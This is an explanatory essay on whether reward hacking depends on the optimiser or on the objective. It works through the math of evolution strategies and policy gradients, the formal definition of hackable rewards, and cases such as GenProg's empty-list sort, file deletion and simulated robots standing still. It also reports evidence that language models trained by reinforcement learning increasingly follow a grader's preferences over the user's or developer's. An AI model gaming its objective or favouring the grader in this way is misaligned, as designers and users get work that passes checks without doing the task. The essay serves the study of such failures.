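# Whether Finding Exploits Depends on the Optimiser or on the Objective

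## How evolutionary search and reinforcement learning improve a policy

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are two families of methods for training a computer system by trial and error. In both, a designer defines a score, and a search procedure called the optimiser tries out behaviours and shifts towards the ones that score well. Neither family needs examples of correct behaviour, so both are useful where nobody can write out the right answer but somebody can grade an attempt, as with walking robots, video games or arithmetic puzzles for language models.

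Both methods sometimes arrive at a behaviour that earns a high score but does nothing for the designer's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. How much the search method contributes to this is an open question. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists a weaker tendency to hack the reward among the advantages of an evolutionary method over reinforcement learning for language models. The opposing view is that the score and the environment mostly determine which exploits turn up, and that any competent optimiser will find them.

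*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers, describes a case involving GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution. GenProg varies the faulty code, runs a set of tests on each variant, and gives more offspring to the variants that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The *objective*, the score that the optimiser is set up to maximise, was the number of tests passed. The *intended goal*, what the designers wanted the score to stand for, was a program that sorts. Returning the empty list was an *exploit*, a behaviour that scores well on the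 objective but fails the intended goal.

In most of the relevant experiments, the optimiser improves a *policy* rather than code. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Its parameters, the numbers inside the network, determine how it behaves. A policy for a simple video game may have a million parameters, and a language model has billions.

### One step of an evolution strategy

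An evolution strategy (ES) treats the policy as a sealed box: parameters go in and a total score comes out. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple version to train simulated walking robots and players of Atari video games. Each iteration starts from the current parameter vector $\theta_t$. The optimiser draws $n$ vectors of random noise, $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, from a standard normal distribution and makes $n$ perturbed copies of the policy with parameters $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\sigma$ sets how far the copies stray. It runs each copy through a whole episode, such as one complete game, and adds up the reward into a single number $F_i$. Then it moves the parameters:

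$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\bigl(F_1\epsilon_1 + F_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + F_n\epsilon_n\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each copy moves the parameters in the direction of its own perturbation, in proportion to its score.

A made-up case with one parameter shows why this works. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the optimiser tries the perturbations +1 and −1, so one copy sits 0.1 above the current value and the other 0.1 below. If the upper copy scores 12 and the lower one 8, the sum in the formula is 12 − 8 = 4. Dividing by $n\sigma = 0.2$ gives 20, which is the slope of the score between the two points. With a million parameters, the same sum estimates slopes along $n$ random directions at once.

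Few implementations use the raw scores. Salimans and colleagues replace each score with its rank within the generation, and Qiu and colleagues convert it to a z-score by subtracting the generation's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This matters for exploits because an exploit's score is often an outlier. Under ranking, a copy that finds a bug worth a million points gets the same top rank as it would for winning by one point. Z-scores are also capped. If 29 copies out of 30 score zero and one scores above zero, that copy's z-score is the square root of 29, about 5.4, whatever its raw score.

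### One step of a policy gradient

A policy-gradient method leaves the parameters alone while it gathers experience, and varies the actions instead. The policy assigns a probability to every available action, and the optimiser samples from those probabilities at each time step, so the same situation leads to different actions on different occasions. Afterwards the optimiser makes an action more probable if the reward that followed it beat expectations, and less probable if it fell short. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of its Spinning Up teaching material, derives the update, which for $N$ recorded episodes comes to:

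$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\,\bigl(\hat R_{i,t} - b(s_{i,t})\bigr)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. $\hat R_{i,t}$ is the reward collected from time $t$ onwards. The baseline $b(s)$ is usually a learned estimate of the reward the policy normally collects from that situation, so the bracket measures how far the actual reward was above or below that estimate. Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

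*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the REINFORCE family of algorithms and proved that their average update never points towards lower expected reward. In the simplest case it treats, a logistic unit chooses between two actions. Suppose one action is an exploit that gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. If the unit chooses the exploit with probability $p$, the average update towards it is $\alpha\,p(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This is about $0.001\alpha$ at $p = 0.001$ and $0.25\alpha$ at $p = 0.5$, some 250 times as large, so the exploit's probability grows slowly while it is rare and then quickly.

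Modern versions such as PPO and GRPO keep this core and limit how much a single update can gain by changing an action's probability. GRPO is a standard choice for language models. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, set its formula beside that of an evolution strategy for the same models. GRPO samples $K$ answers to the same prompt and gives the $i$-th answer, which earned reward $r_i$, the weight

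$$w_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d + c}$$

Here $m$ is the average reward of the $K$ answers, $d$ is their standard deviation, and $c$ is a small constant. The group's average replaces the expectation. Apart from $c$, this is the z-score again, so evolution and reinforcement learning both limit the weight of a single very high reward. If all $K$ answers earn the same reward, every weight is zero. The update does not reinforce an exploit that no answer uses, or one that every answer uses equally well.

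### The reward enters only as a number

It is tempting to suppose that reinforcement learning follows the slope of the reward function while evolution gropes about without it. The derivation of the policy gradient shows otherwise. The expected reward is a sum over everything that could happen in an episode, each possible course of events $\tau$ weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,R(\tau)$$

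Changing the parameters changes how probable each course of events is. It does not change what a given course of events is worth. The derivative therefore falls on $P$ alone, and the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$ turns the result back into an average that the optimiser can estimate by sampling:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau\mid\theta)\bigr]$$

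The logarithm of $P$ splits into terms for the starting state, the environment's responses and the policy's choices. Only the last of these depends on $\theta$, so the optimiser only has to differentiate the policy network, and the reward can come from a test suite, a physics simulator with rounding errors or a person's grade. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, use the term black-box optimisation for search that can learn how well a solution performs but has no access to the function that scores it. Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning both treat the reward this way, so neither can inspect the scoring code for loopholes.

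"Gradient-based" describes how the policy is updated. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) applies the label to policy gradients, evolution strategies and Q-learning (a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action), and points out that none of them requires differentiating through the reward function.

The evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues is closely related to reinforcement learning because its update formula can be derived from the identity above. If the random draw is a whole parameter vector, $\tilde\theta = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$, instead of a course of events, the gradient becomes the average of $F(\tilde\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tilde\theta;\theta)$. For normally distributed noise, $\nabla_\theta \log p$ is $(\tilde\theta - \theta)/\sigma^2$, which equals $\epsilon/\sigma$. Substituting this and estimating the average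 from $n$ samples gives exactly the evolution strategy's update formula. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, go through these steps and call the algorithm equivalent to a policy gradient, except that it uses ranks instead of raw scores. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a post that accompanied the research, describes reinforcement learning as "guess and check" on actions and an evolution strategy as "guess and check" on parameters.

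Policy gradients and evolution strategies still differ in where randomness enters. A policy gradient draws new *action noise* at every time step, while an evolution strategy draws *parameter noise* once and holds it for the whole episode. An evolution strategy therefore maximises the average score of a distribution of neighbouring policies rather than the score of a single policy.

This difference can lead two optimisers with closely related formulas to very different networks, even when their scores are nearly the same. Hoy and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter language model both ways on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with the evolution strategy and to 74.5% with GRPO. Yet the evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did, and in a direction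 almost at right angles to GRPO's. Hoy and colleagues attribute most of that distance to a random walk along directions that hardly affect the task. These results don't show whether the two networks game their objectives at different rates, since accuracy on a puzzle does not measure gaming.

### Genetic algorithms and methods that keep diversity

Other evolutionary methods do not estimate a gradient. The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues scores a population of $N$ networks and keeps the best $T$ as parents. It then makes $N-1$ children, each by picking a parent at random and adding noise to a copy of its parameters. It fills the last place in the new generation with an unaltered copy of the best network, which is called elitism. Because the score from a single game is noisy, the algorithm runs each of the top ten networks for 30 more episodes before choosing the best. This simple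 algorithm trained networks with more than four million parameters, and on 13 Atari games it did roughly as well as an evolution strategy and two reinforcement learning methods.

In the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, a lucky perturbation contributes one of the $n$ terms averaged in the update, and the resulting policy may not reproduce the lucky behaviour. A genetic algorithm does no averaging, so the lucky network carries over unchanged if it scores best on replay. The older "canonical" evolution strategy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested falls between the two, because it discards all but the best 50 of 798 offspring and takes a weighted mean of those. Anyone making a claim about what "evolution" does with exploits should therefore specify which of these procedures they mean.

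Some evolutionary methods also change what selection favours. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) set out in *Abandoning Objectives*, ignores the objective and selects for behaviour unlike anything seen so far. In Such and colleagues' version, the researcher first defines a numerical description of behaviour. Each network's description then has a 1% chance of being added to an archive, and a network's novelty is its average distance to the 25 nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites keeps the objective but divides solutions into cells by features that the user picks, such as a robot's height and weight. Each cell holds the best solution of its kind, and a new solution competes only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre but unusual solution can survive for a long time and leave descendants.

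Evolutionary methods don't all optimise the same thing, which complicates any comparison of optimisers. A policy gradient and the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues can optimise the same score. Novelty search optimises a different one, so any exploit it finds was found without a reward for the exploit's payoff.

### Whether an exploit exists, is found and is kept

Training produces a policy that games its objective only if an exploit exists, the search finds it, and the updates keep it. The optimiser plays a different role in each condition.

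The search method does not affect whether an exploit exists, which depends on the objective, the environment and the range of behaviours that the policy can produce. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed, measured as average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and scored by falling over. Sims removed the exploit by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed, without changing the search method. If an optimiser never games an objective, that is weaker evidence about whether an exploit exists, because the optimiser may have missed it. Mouret and Clune describe the same ambiguity in their map, where a cell may stay empty because no solution of that kind exists or because the search failed to produce one.

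An optimiser can find an exploit only if it generates at least one candidate that uses it. Whether it does depends partly on luck and partly on which candidates the method's noise tends to produce. A single such candidate may be enough. In another GenProg experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files on disk. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and its peers.

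Retention means that the updates make the behaviour common and dependable. The weighting of outliers, averaging and elitism all affect it. Discovering an exploit does not guarantee retention. An evolution strategy tested by Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a bug worth nearly a million points in the Atari game Q\*bert, but the trained network still scored low in 22 of 30 test games. How often the starting policy hacks also does not determine how soon hacking becomes common. *SimHack* (2026) measures the onset of reward hacking by the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hack. A policy that hacked more before training sometimes took much longer to reach that point than one that hacked less, and a policy that seldom hacked at first could discover an exploit and amplify it rapidly. The same starting policy also reached the threshold at very different times under different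 training recipes. A recipe has many components besides the optimiser, so this result shows that the course of training matters but does not isolate the effect of the search method.

If an exploit exists, the share of training runs that end up using it is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance of keeping it once found. Two methods can therefore have the same rate for different reasons. For example, if one method finds an exploit in 90% of runs and keeps it in 10% of those, and another finds it in 10% of runs and keeps it in 90% of those, both end up using it in 9% of runs. Changing the update rule would affect the first method's rate more, and changing the noise would affect the second's more.

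### What dependence on the optimiser would look like

The *gaming rate* is the share of training runs, or of attempts by a trained system, that use an exploit. The tables below cover two optimisers, each applied to two objectives. They give the gaming rate as a share of training runs, and all the figures are invented for illustration.

*Illustration: the objective settles the gaming rate*

| | Objective A | Objective B |
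|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 80% | 5% |
| Policy gradient | 80% | 5% |

Here it makes no difference which method a designer picks, and a great deal of difference how the designer writes the score. Had the evolution strategy gamed both objectives in 80% of runs and the policy gradient both in 5%, the optimiser would settle the rate and the objective would be irrelevant. There is a further possibility, which neither camp in the argument tends to have in mind:

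*Illustration: the combination settles the gaming rate*

| | Objective A | Objective B |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 80% | 10% |
| Policy gradient | 10% | 80% |

The result now depends entirely on which optimiser is paired with which objective. The averages don't show this, because each optimiser averages 45% over the two objectives and each objective averages 45% over the two optimisers. Such a pattern could arise if objective A had an exploit that parameter noise reaches easily and action noise hardly ever does, and objective B had the reverse.

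An experiment that compares two optimisers on a single objective fills in only one column of the table. In the second table, the results for objective A alone would suggest that evolution is eight times as prone to gaming as reinforcement learning, and the results for objective B alone would suggest the reverse. A collection of striking cases from one research tradition fills in only one row, and it usually leaves out the runs in which nothing odd happened.

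The number of runs behind each cell also matters. Such and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm five times per Atari game, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained each method three times. An exploit with a true gaming rate of 10% will fail to appear in any of three runs about 73% of the time, and in any of five runs about 59% of the time. Studies this small can show that a method is able to find an exploit, but they provide little information about how often it does. A zero in one row and a single hit in the other is therefore weak evidence that the optimisers differ.

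Real rates may well fall between these patterns. For example, an evolution strategy might game objective A in 80% of runs and objective B in 20%, while a policy gradient might game them in 60% and 5%. The choice of optimiser would then change the rate by 15 to 20 percentage points, and the choice of objective would change it by 55 to 60, about three times as much.

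## What makes an objective exploitable, whichever method searches it

An optimiser can only game an objective that has an exploit in it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this condition mathematically. It represents the intended goal as a second reward function, the *true reward*, which would grade every policy correctly if anyone could write it down. Researchers call the objective a *proxy* because it stands in for the true reward.

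### Two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders

Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total that policy $\pi$ can expect to earn on the objective, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total on the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains a pair, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable relative to it. Two policies that tie under one reward but not the other don't count as such a pair.

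Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is one point per clean room, but the objective pays one point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Three of the robot's possible policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Objective | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
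| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |

The top two rows are in opposite orders in the two columns, so the rewards are hackable. The robot that cleans everything scores at least as high as the others in both columns, so no pair that includes it reverses order. If the robot could not clean the bedroom and kitchen without also cleaning the attic, the middle row would disappear and the same objective would be unhackable relative to the two remaining policies.

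An objective that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom does better. It gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, but a clean kitchen is worth no more than a clean attic or a clean bedroom, and there are no reversals among the eight possible combinations of clean rooms.

### Why almost every objective has an exploit somewhere

That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the attic-and-bedroom objective and 1 on the true reward. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, averages 0.5 on both. It therefore scores higher than the kitchen-cleaning robot on the objective, even though its true reward is lower on average.

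Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Relative to the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the visit count $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ measures how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function defines a direction in which value rises. If two reward functions define different directions, some small changes to the visit counts raise value under one and lower it under the other. A set of policies with volume in this space contains points with neighbours in every direction, so some of these changes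 are possible within the set. The same is true of the set of policies that score close to the maximum and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so neither restriction removes the problem.

A finite set is different because it may contain no policy in the bad directions. An environment with finitely many situations and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and Skalse and colleagues prove that for finite sets of policies, every true reward has an unhackable objective that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, an objective can only rank them as the true reward does, rank them in the opposite order or rank them equally.

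The theorem guarantees that a safe objective exists, but a designer who cannot write down the true reward cannot check whether their own objective is safe. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic result with a model from principal–agent economics, in which reward hacking is an equilibrium under any finite evaluation system. It recommends that designers widen the evaluation when they give an agent new tools. New tools enlarge the policy set, much as the coin did for the robot.

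### How the optimiser enters through the policy set

Neither $J_1$ nor $J_2$ depends on the optimiser, and Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about how training proceeds. Their definition can depend on the search method only if we take $\Pi$ to be the set of policies that a given method might produce.

A policy gradient needs a stochastic policy, while an evolution strategy can also train a deterministic one. In a finite environment, the same objective could therefore be hackable for a policy gradient and unhackable for an evolution strategy that trains deterministic policies. I don't expect this to matter much in practice, because a video game has so many deterministic policies that the objective could easily rank two of them in the opposite order from the intended goal.

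The theorem about stochastic policies does not cover sets of policies that have no volume in the space of all stochastic policies. A network with a million parameters can express only such a set if it plays a game with many more than a million situations. Skalse and colleagues construct one infinite set without volume for which the theorem's conclusion holds and another for which it fails.

The larger difference is that a training run visits only a tiny part of the policy set, and which part depends on the method, the starting policy and the budget. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A dishwashing robot's objective would rank a robot that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty below one that washes them. This is a reversal, but no training run will come across the first robot. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work weight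 each reversal by the probability of meeting it during optimisation, which would depend on the optimiser.

Later definitions compare only policies that training actually reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the objective and the true reward correlate. Optimising the objective counts as hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the older definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the current objective. Both definitions exclude reversals that no one would encounter, but they also assume that training reaches or nearly reaches the optimum.

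### The argument from a shared optimum

If training does get there, the case for the objective is strong. Suppose an evolution strategy and a policy gradient search the same policy set and each finds a policy with the highest score in it. Then

$$J_1(\pi_{\text{ES}}) = \max_{\pi\in\Pi} J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi_{\text{PG}})$$

If only one policy attains that maximum, the two methods have found the same behaviour, and if that behaviour is an exploit, both have found it. The methods can find different behaviours only if at least one fails to reach the maximum or if several policies attain it.

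Ties are common, however. The cleaning robot earns the maximum of 1 on the attic objective whether it cleans one room or three. GenProg's empty list passed every test, but so would a program that sorted correctly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses the same situation in language models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program accepts or rejects each answer. If $p_G$ is the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ the probability of a hack that the verifier accepts, the expected reward is

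$$p = p_G + p_H$$

A pass-or-fail objective with an exploit gives the same reward to a correct response and to one that cheats. A model that gets every response accepted could be solving every task, cheating on every task, or doing some of each. Even perfect optimisers of the same objective can therefore have gaming rates anywhere from 0 to 100%.

The argument is stronger when the exploit scores higher than playing the game as intended, as the million-point bug in Q\*bert did. Even then, it holds only if both methods maximise the same quantity. An evolution strategy maximises the average score over neighbouring policies, and the policy with the highest average may not be the one with the highest score.

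Both methods must also find the exploit. Skalse and colleagues cite work on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, in which better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that scored far above earlier results and broke the simulator. Earlier optimisers had not found this gait on the same task.

### Methods that lock onto an inferior action

A method that converges with exact gradients can fail on even a very simple problem when it has to estimate them. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies three policy-gradient methods on a problem with one situation and a fixed positive reward for each action. With exact gradients, all three converge to the action with the highest reward. When the gradients are estimated from sampled actions, the standard method still does, but the natural policy gradient and a normalised variant can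 settle permanently on any of the actions.

The size of the steps explains why. In this setting, the natural policy gradient raises the score that determines a sampled action's probability by the action's reward divided by that probability. Suppose an exploit has a reward of 1, an honest action has a reward of 0.5, the two start out equally likely and the learning rate is 1. If the first three samples are honest, the exploit's probability falls from 50% to about 9%. Under the standard policy gradient, it falls to about 24% after the same three samples, because the standard step shrinks towards zero as an action approaches certainty. The natural step never shrinks below the reward, so the method keeps reinforcing the action it already favours and may never sample the higher-reward action again.

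Here the lock-in protects the designer, because it keeps the method from finding the exploit. If the payoffs were swapped, the lock-in would keep the method on the exploit even though honest behaviour would score higher.

A small change to the policy update can determine which action the policy converges to. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that, given two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, natural policy gradient with a fixed negative baseline can converge to the action with reward 0. With a baseline of −1, that action's reward is 1 above the baseline every time the policy samples it, so the update reinforces it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that using the policy's own expected reward as the baseline restores convergence to the best action.

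Mei and colleagues note that researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural policy gradient. But PPO normally has a learned baseline, so the failure may not carry over. These results also compare policy gradients with one another, not with evolution. They do show that "both methods reach the optimum" is a substantial assumption even with only two actions.

### Exploits too rare to reinforce

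With a language model the number of possible outputs is enormous, and sampling matters more. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that a language model gives every permitted output some positive probability, yet many outputs are so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling will produce them. If an output has probability $s$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is

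$$1-(1-s)^n$$

An exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 per sample is almost certain to appear in 100,000 samples, while one with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing.

Wu and colleagues measured how far reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. Across their benchmarks, one trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved within the sampling budget, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. If the same pattern holds for exploits, which these experiments did not test, policy-gradient training would mostly increase the frequency of exploits that the starting model already produces occasionally.

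More sampling would not entirely remove this bias. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a policy gradient with exact gradients, so that every output contributes to every update whether or not anyone samples it. In their basic case, the score behind an output's probability grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. With two actions that pay 1 and 0, this is Williams's $p(1-p)$ again, so a rare exploit starts slowly here too. Shang and colleagues prove that if an objective misgrades only outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on it yields nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. The guarantee weakens with time, since the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training.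 It also depends on small steps along the gradient, so it does not cover a method that makes large random changes to the parameters.

### How the path affects divergence from the true reward

The same equation implies that training can stall well short of the maximum. Shang and colleagues ran a policy gradient on a problem where one output had a reward of 1, another had 0.8 and the rest had −1. When the 0.8 output was initially much more likely than the best one, the policy concentrated its probability on the 0.8 output and stayed there for a long time. The delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability falls. Stalling therefore postpones exploitation if the best-scoring output is an exploit and the second-best is legitimate, but prolongs it if the second-best is the exploit and the best is legitimate.

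Two objectives with the same optimum can therefore lead the same optimiser to different results. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a language model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One objective gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both, so a response that satisfied both got the top score under either. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the model trained with partial credit could end up satisfying only the easy one, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing objective learned to satisfy both. The pattern had exceptions, but it is evidence against drawing conclusions about either optimisers or objectives from the optimum alone.

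Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward often rises during training before it falls. The visit counts of all policies form a solid with flat faces. From a point inside the solid, the steepest path up the objective is a straight line, and the true reward also increases along it if the objective and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart. Each time the path hits a face, it has to turn and run along the surface, and the true reward may decline in the new direction.

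In small simulated environments with randomly drawn rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found such a decline in 19.3% of experiments. They varied the strength of optimisation in two ways, both based on value iteration, an exact planning method for small problems. They expect most policy-optimisation methods to follow roughly the steepest path, but they did not compare evolution with policy gradients.

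Their remedy applies to any sequence of policies, whatever method produced it. Given an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, it stops training when the objective's gain per unit of movement through the space of visit counts falls below a threshold. This prevented the decline in every experiment, but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The amount of optimisation and the angle between the rewards mattered here, and the choice of optimiser did not.

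However, the gaming rate can rise without the true reward falling. Suppose a language model starts with 40% correct responses and 10% accepted hacks. If training takes it to 45% and 15%, hacks have grown from a fifth of accepted responses to a quarter, but correctness has improved, so the change is not a reversal in Skalse and colleagues' sense. If further training takes it to 35% and 30%, the reward has risen again while correctness has fallen, which is a reversal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives the condition under which reward rises while correctness falls, and notes that this condition can hold at one moment in training and fail at another.

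### Whether a trained policy looks for reward

So far an exploit has had to turn up by chance before training could reinforce it. A policy that understood how its behaviour was graded might look for exploits on purpose. Whether training produces such policies is part of a long dispute over whether trained systems themselves optimise reward.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that policy-gradient training does not by itself produce agents that seek reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes more inclined to put rubbish in bins, but the update does not give it the aim of obtaining reward by other means, such as pressing the button that dispenses it. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest-scoring policy assume that the learner tries every action often enough, which no real system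 does. A high-reward exploit therefore has no effect on the training of a policy that has never tried it.

Critics reply that a simple training method can produce a policy that plans. Suppose a policy repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which pays, and which one pays changes from time to time. A network without memory learns to pull one lever and keeps pulling it after the change. A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to switch after a few failures, without further changes to its parameters. The training method does no planning, but it has produced a policy that responds to reward. Turner has since accepted that language models weaken part of the original argument, because they already contain information about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

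A policy that can work out what the grader accepts may produce an exploit on its first attempt at a new task, and the kind of noise the optimiser adds then matters less. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning pushes language models in this direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's, and this difference tended to grow from early to late checkpoints.

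Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped from narrow habit, without reasoning about the grader. Such a habit still has to arise by chance first.

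## Noise in the actions and noise in the parameters

The habits an agent develops by chance depend partly on whether the optimiser adds noise to the actions or to the parameters. In two studies, a robotics group in Rome trained agents with both kinds of optimiser on the same objectives, and examined the agents' behaviour as well as their scores.

### Robots that learned to stand still

Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2020), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, trained five simulated robots to walk towards a distant target in PyBullet, a free physics simulator. The robots, called Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid, have between 3 and 17 motorised joints. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, but for every robot except HalfCheetah it ends early if the torso drops too low. PyBullet's standard reward, which its designers wrote with reinforcement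 learning in mind, adds up six components at every step:

| Component | Humanoid | Other robots |
|---|---|---|
| Speed towards the target | counted in full | counted in full |
| Bonus for staying upright | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Electricity cost (motor action times joint speed) | weight −8.5 | weight −2.0 |
| Stall cost (squared motor action) | weight −0.425 | weight −0.1 |
| Each joint at its limit | −0.1 | −0.1 |
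| Falling | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Only the first component measures the intended goal. The others are there to make walking easier to learn or more natural.

Pagliuca and colleagues trained each robot ten times with PPO and ten times with OpenAI-ES, the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues. Each run lasted 50 million steps. The evolution strategy's policies were deterministic except for a tiny random disturbance to each action, with a standard deviation of 0.01. PPO's policies were stochastic, and PPO learned how much noise to use along with the policy's other parameters.

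The evolution strategy earned more reward than PPO on four of the five robots, all except Humanoid. But PPO's robots were much better at walking to the target, so choosing by reward alone would have meant picking the wrong method for those four. In most runs, the evolution strategy's robots had found a posture they could hold without moving, which collected the upright bonus and avoided the costs of movement. Its humanoid could not hold a pose for long, so it moved on the spot to delay falling.

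Standing still was an exploit, but it was not the highest-scoring behaviour. Its bonus of 1.0 per step comes to at most 1,000 points per episode. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained two of the same robots with TD3, another reinforcement learning method, and reached about 2,460 points on Walker2D and 2,300 on Hopper. The evolution strategy got stuck on an exploit that scored less than half as much as walking well, so the argument from a shared optimum does not apply to these robots.

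Other methods that add noise to parameters get stuck in the same way. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained deterministic policies with a simplified relative of the evolution strategy in a different simulator, MuJoCo. Its humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps is worth nearly 5,000. Their humanoids stood still until the researchers subtracted this bonus during training, after which the method found policies that averaged over 11,500 points on the standard reward. Earlier papers had counted a score of 2,500 or 5,280 on this task as success, but Mania and colleagues point out that a humanoid can pass 5,000 by standing still and toppling forward at the end. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) also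 reports humanoids standing on the spot, and subtracts the bonus too.

### Rewards rewritten for the evolution strategy

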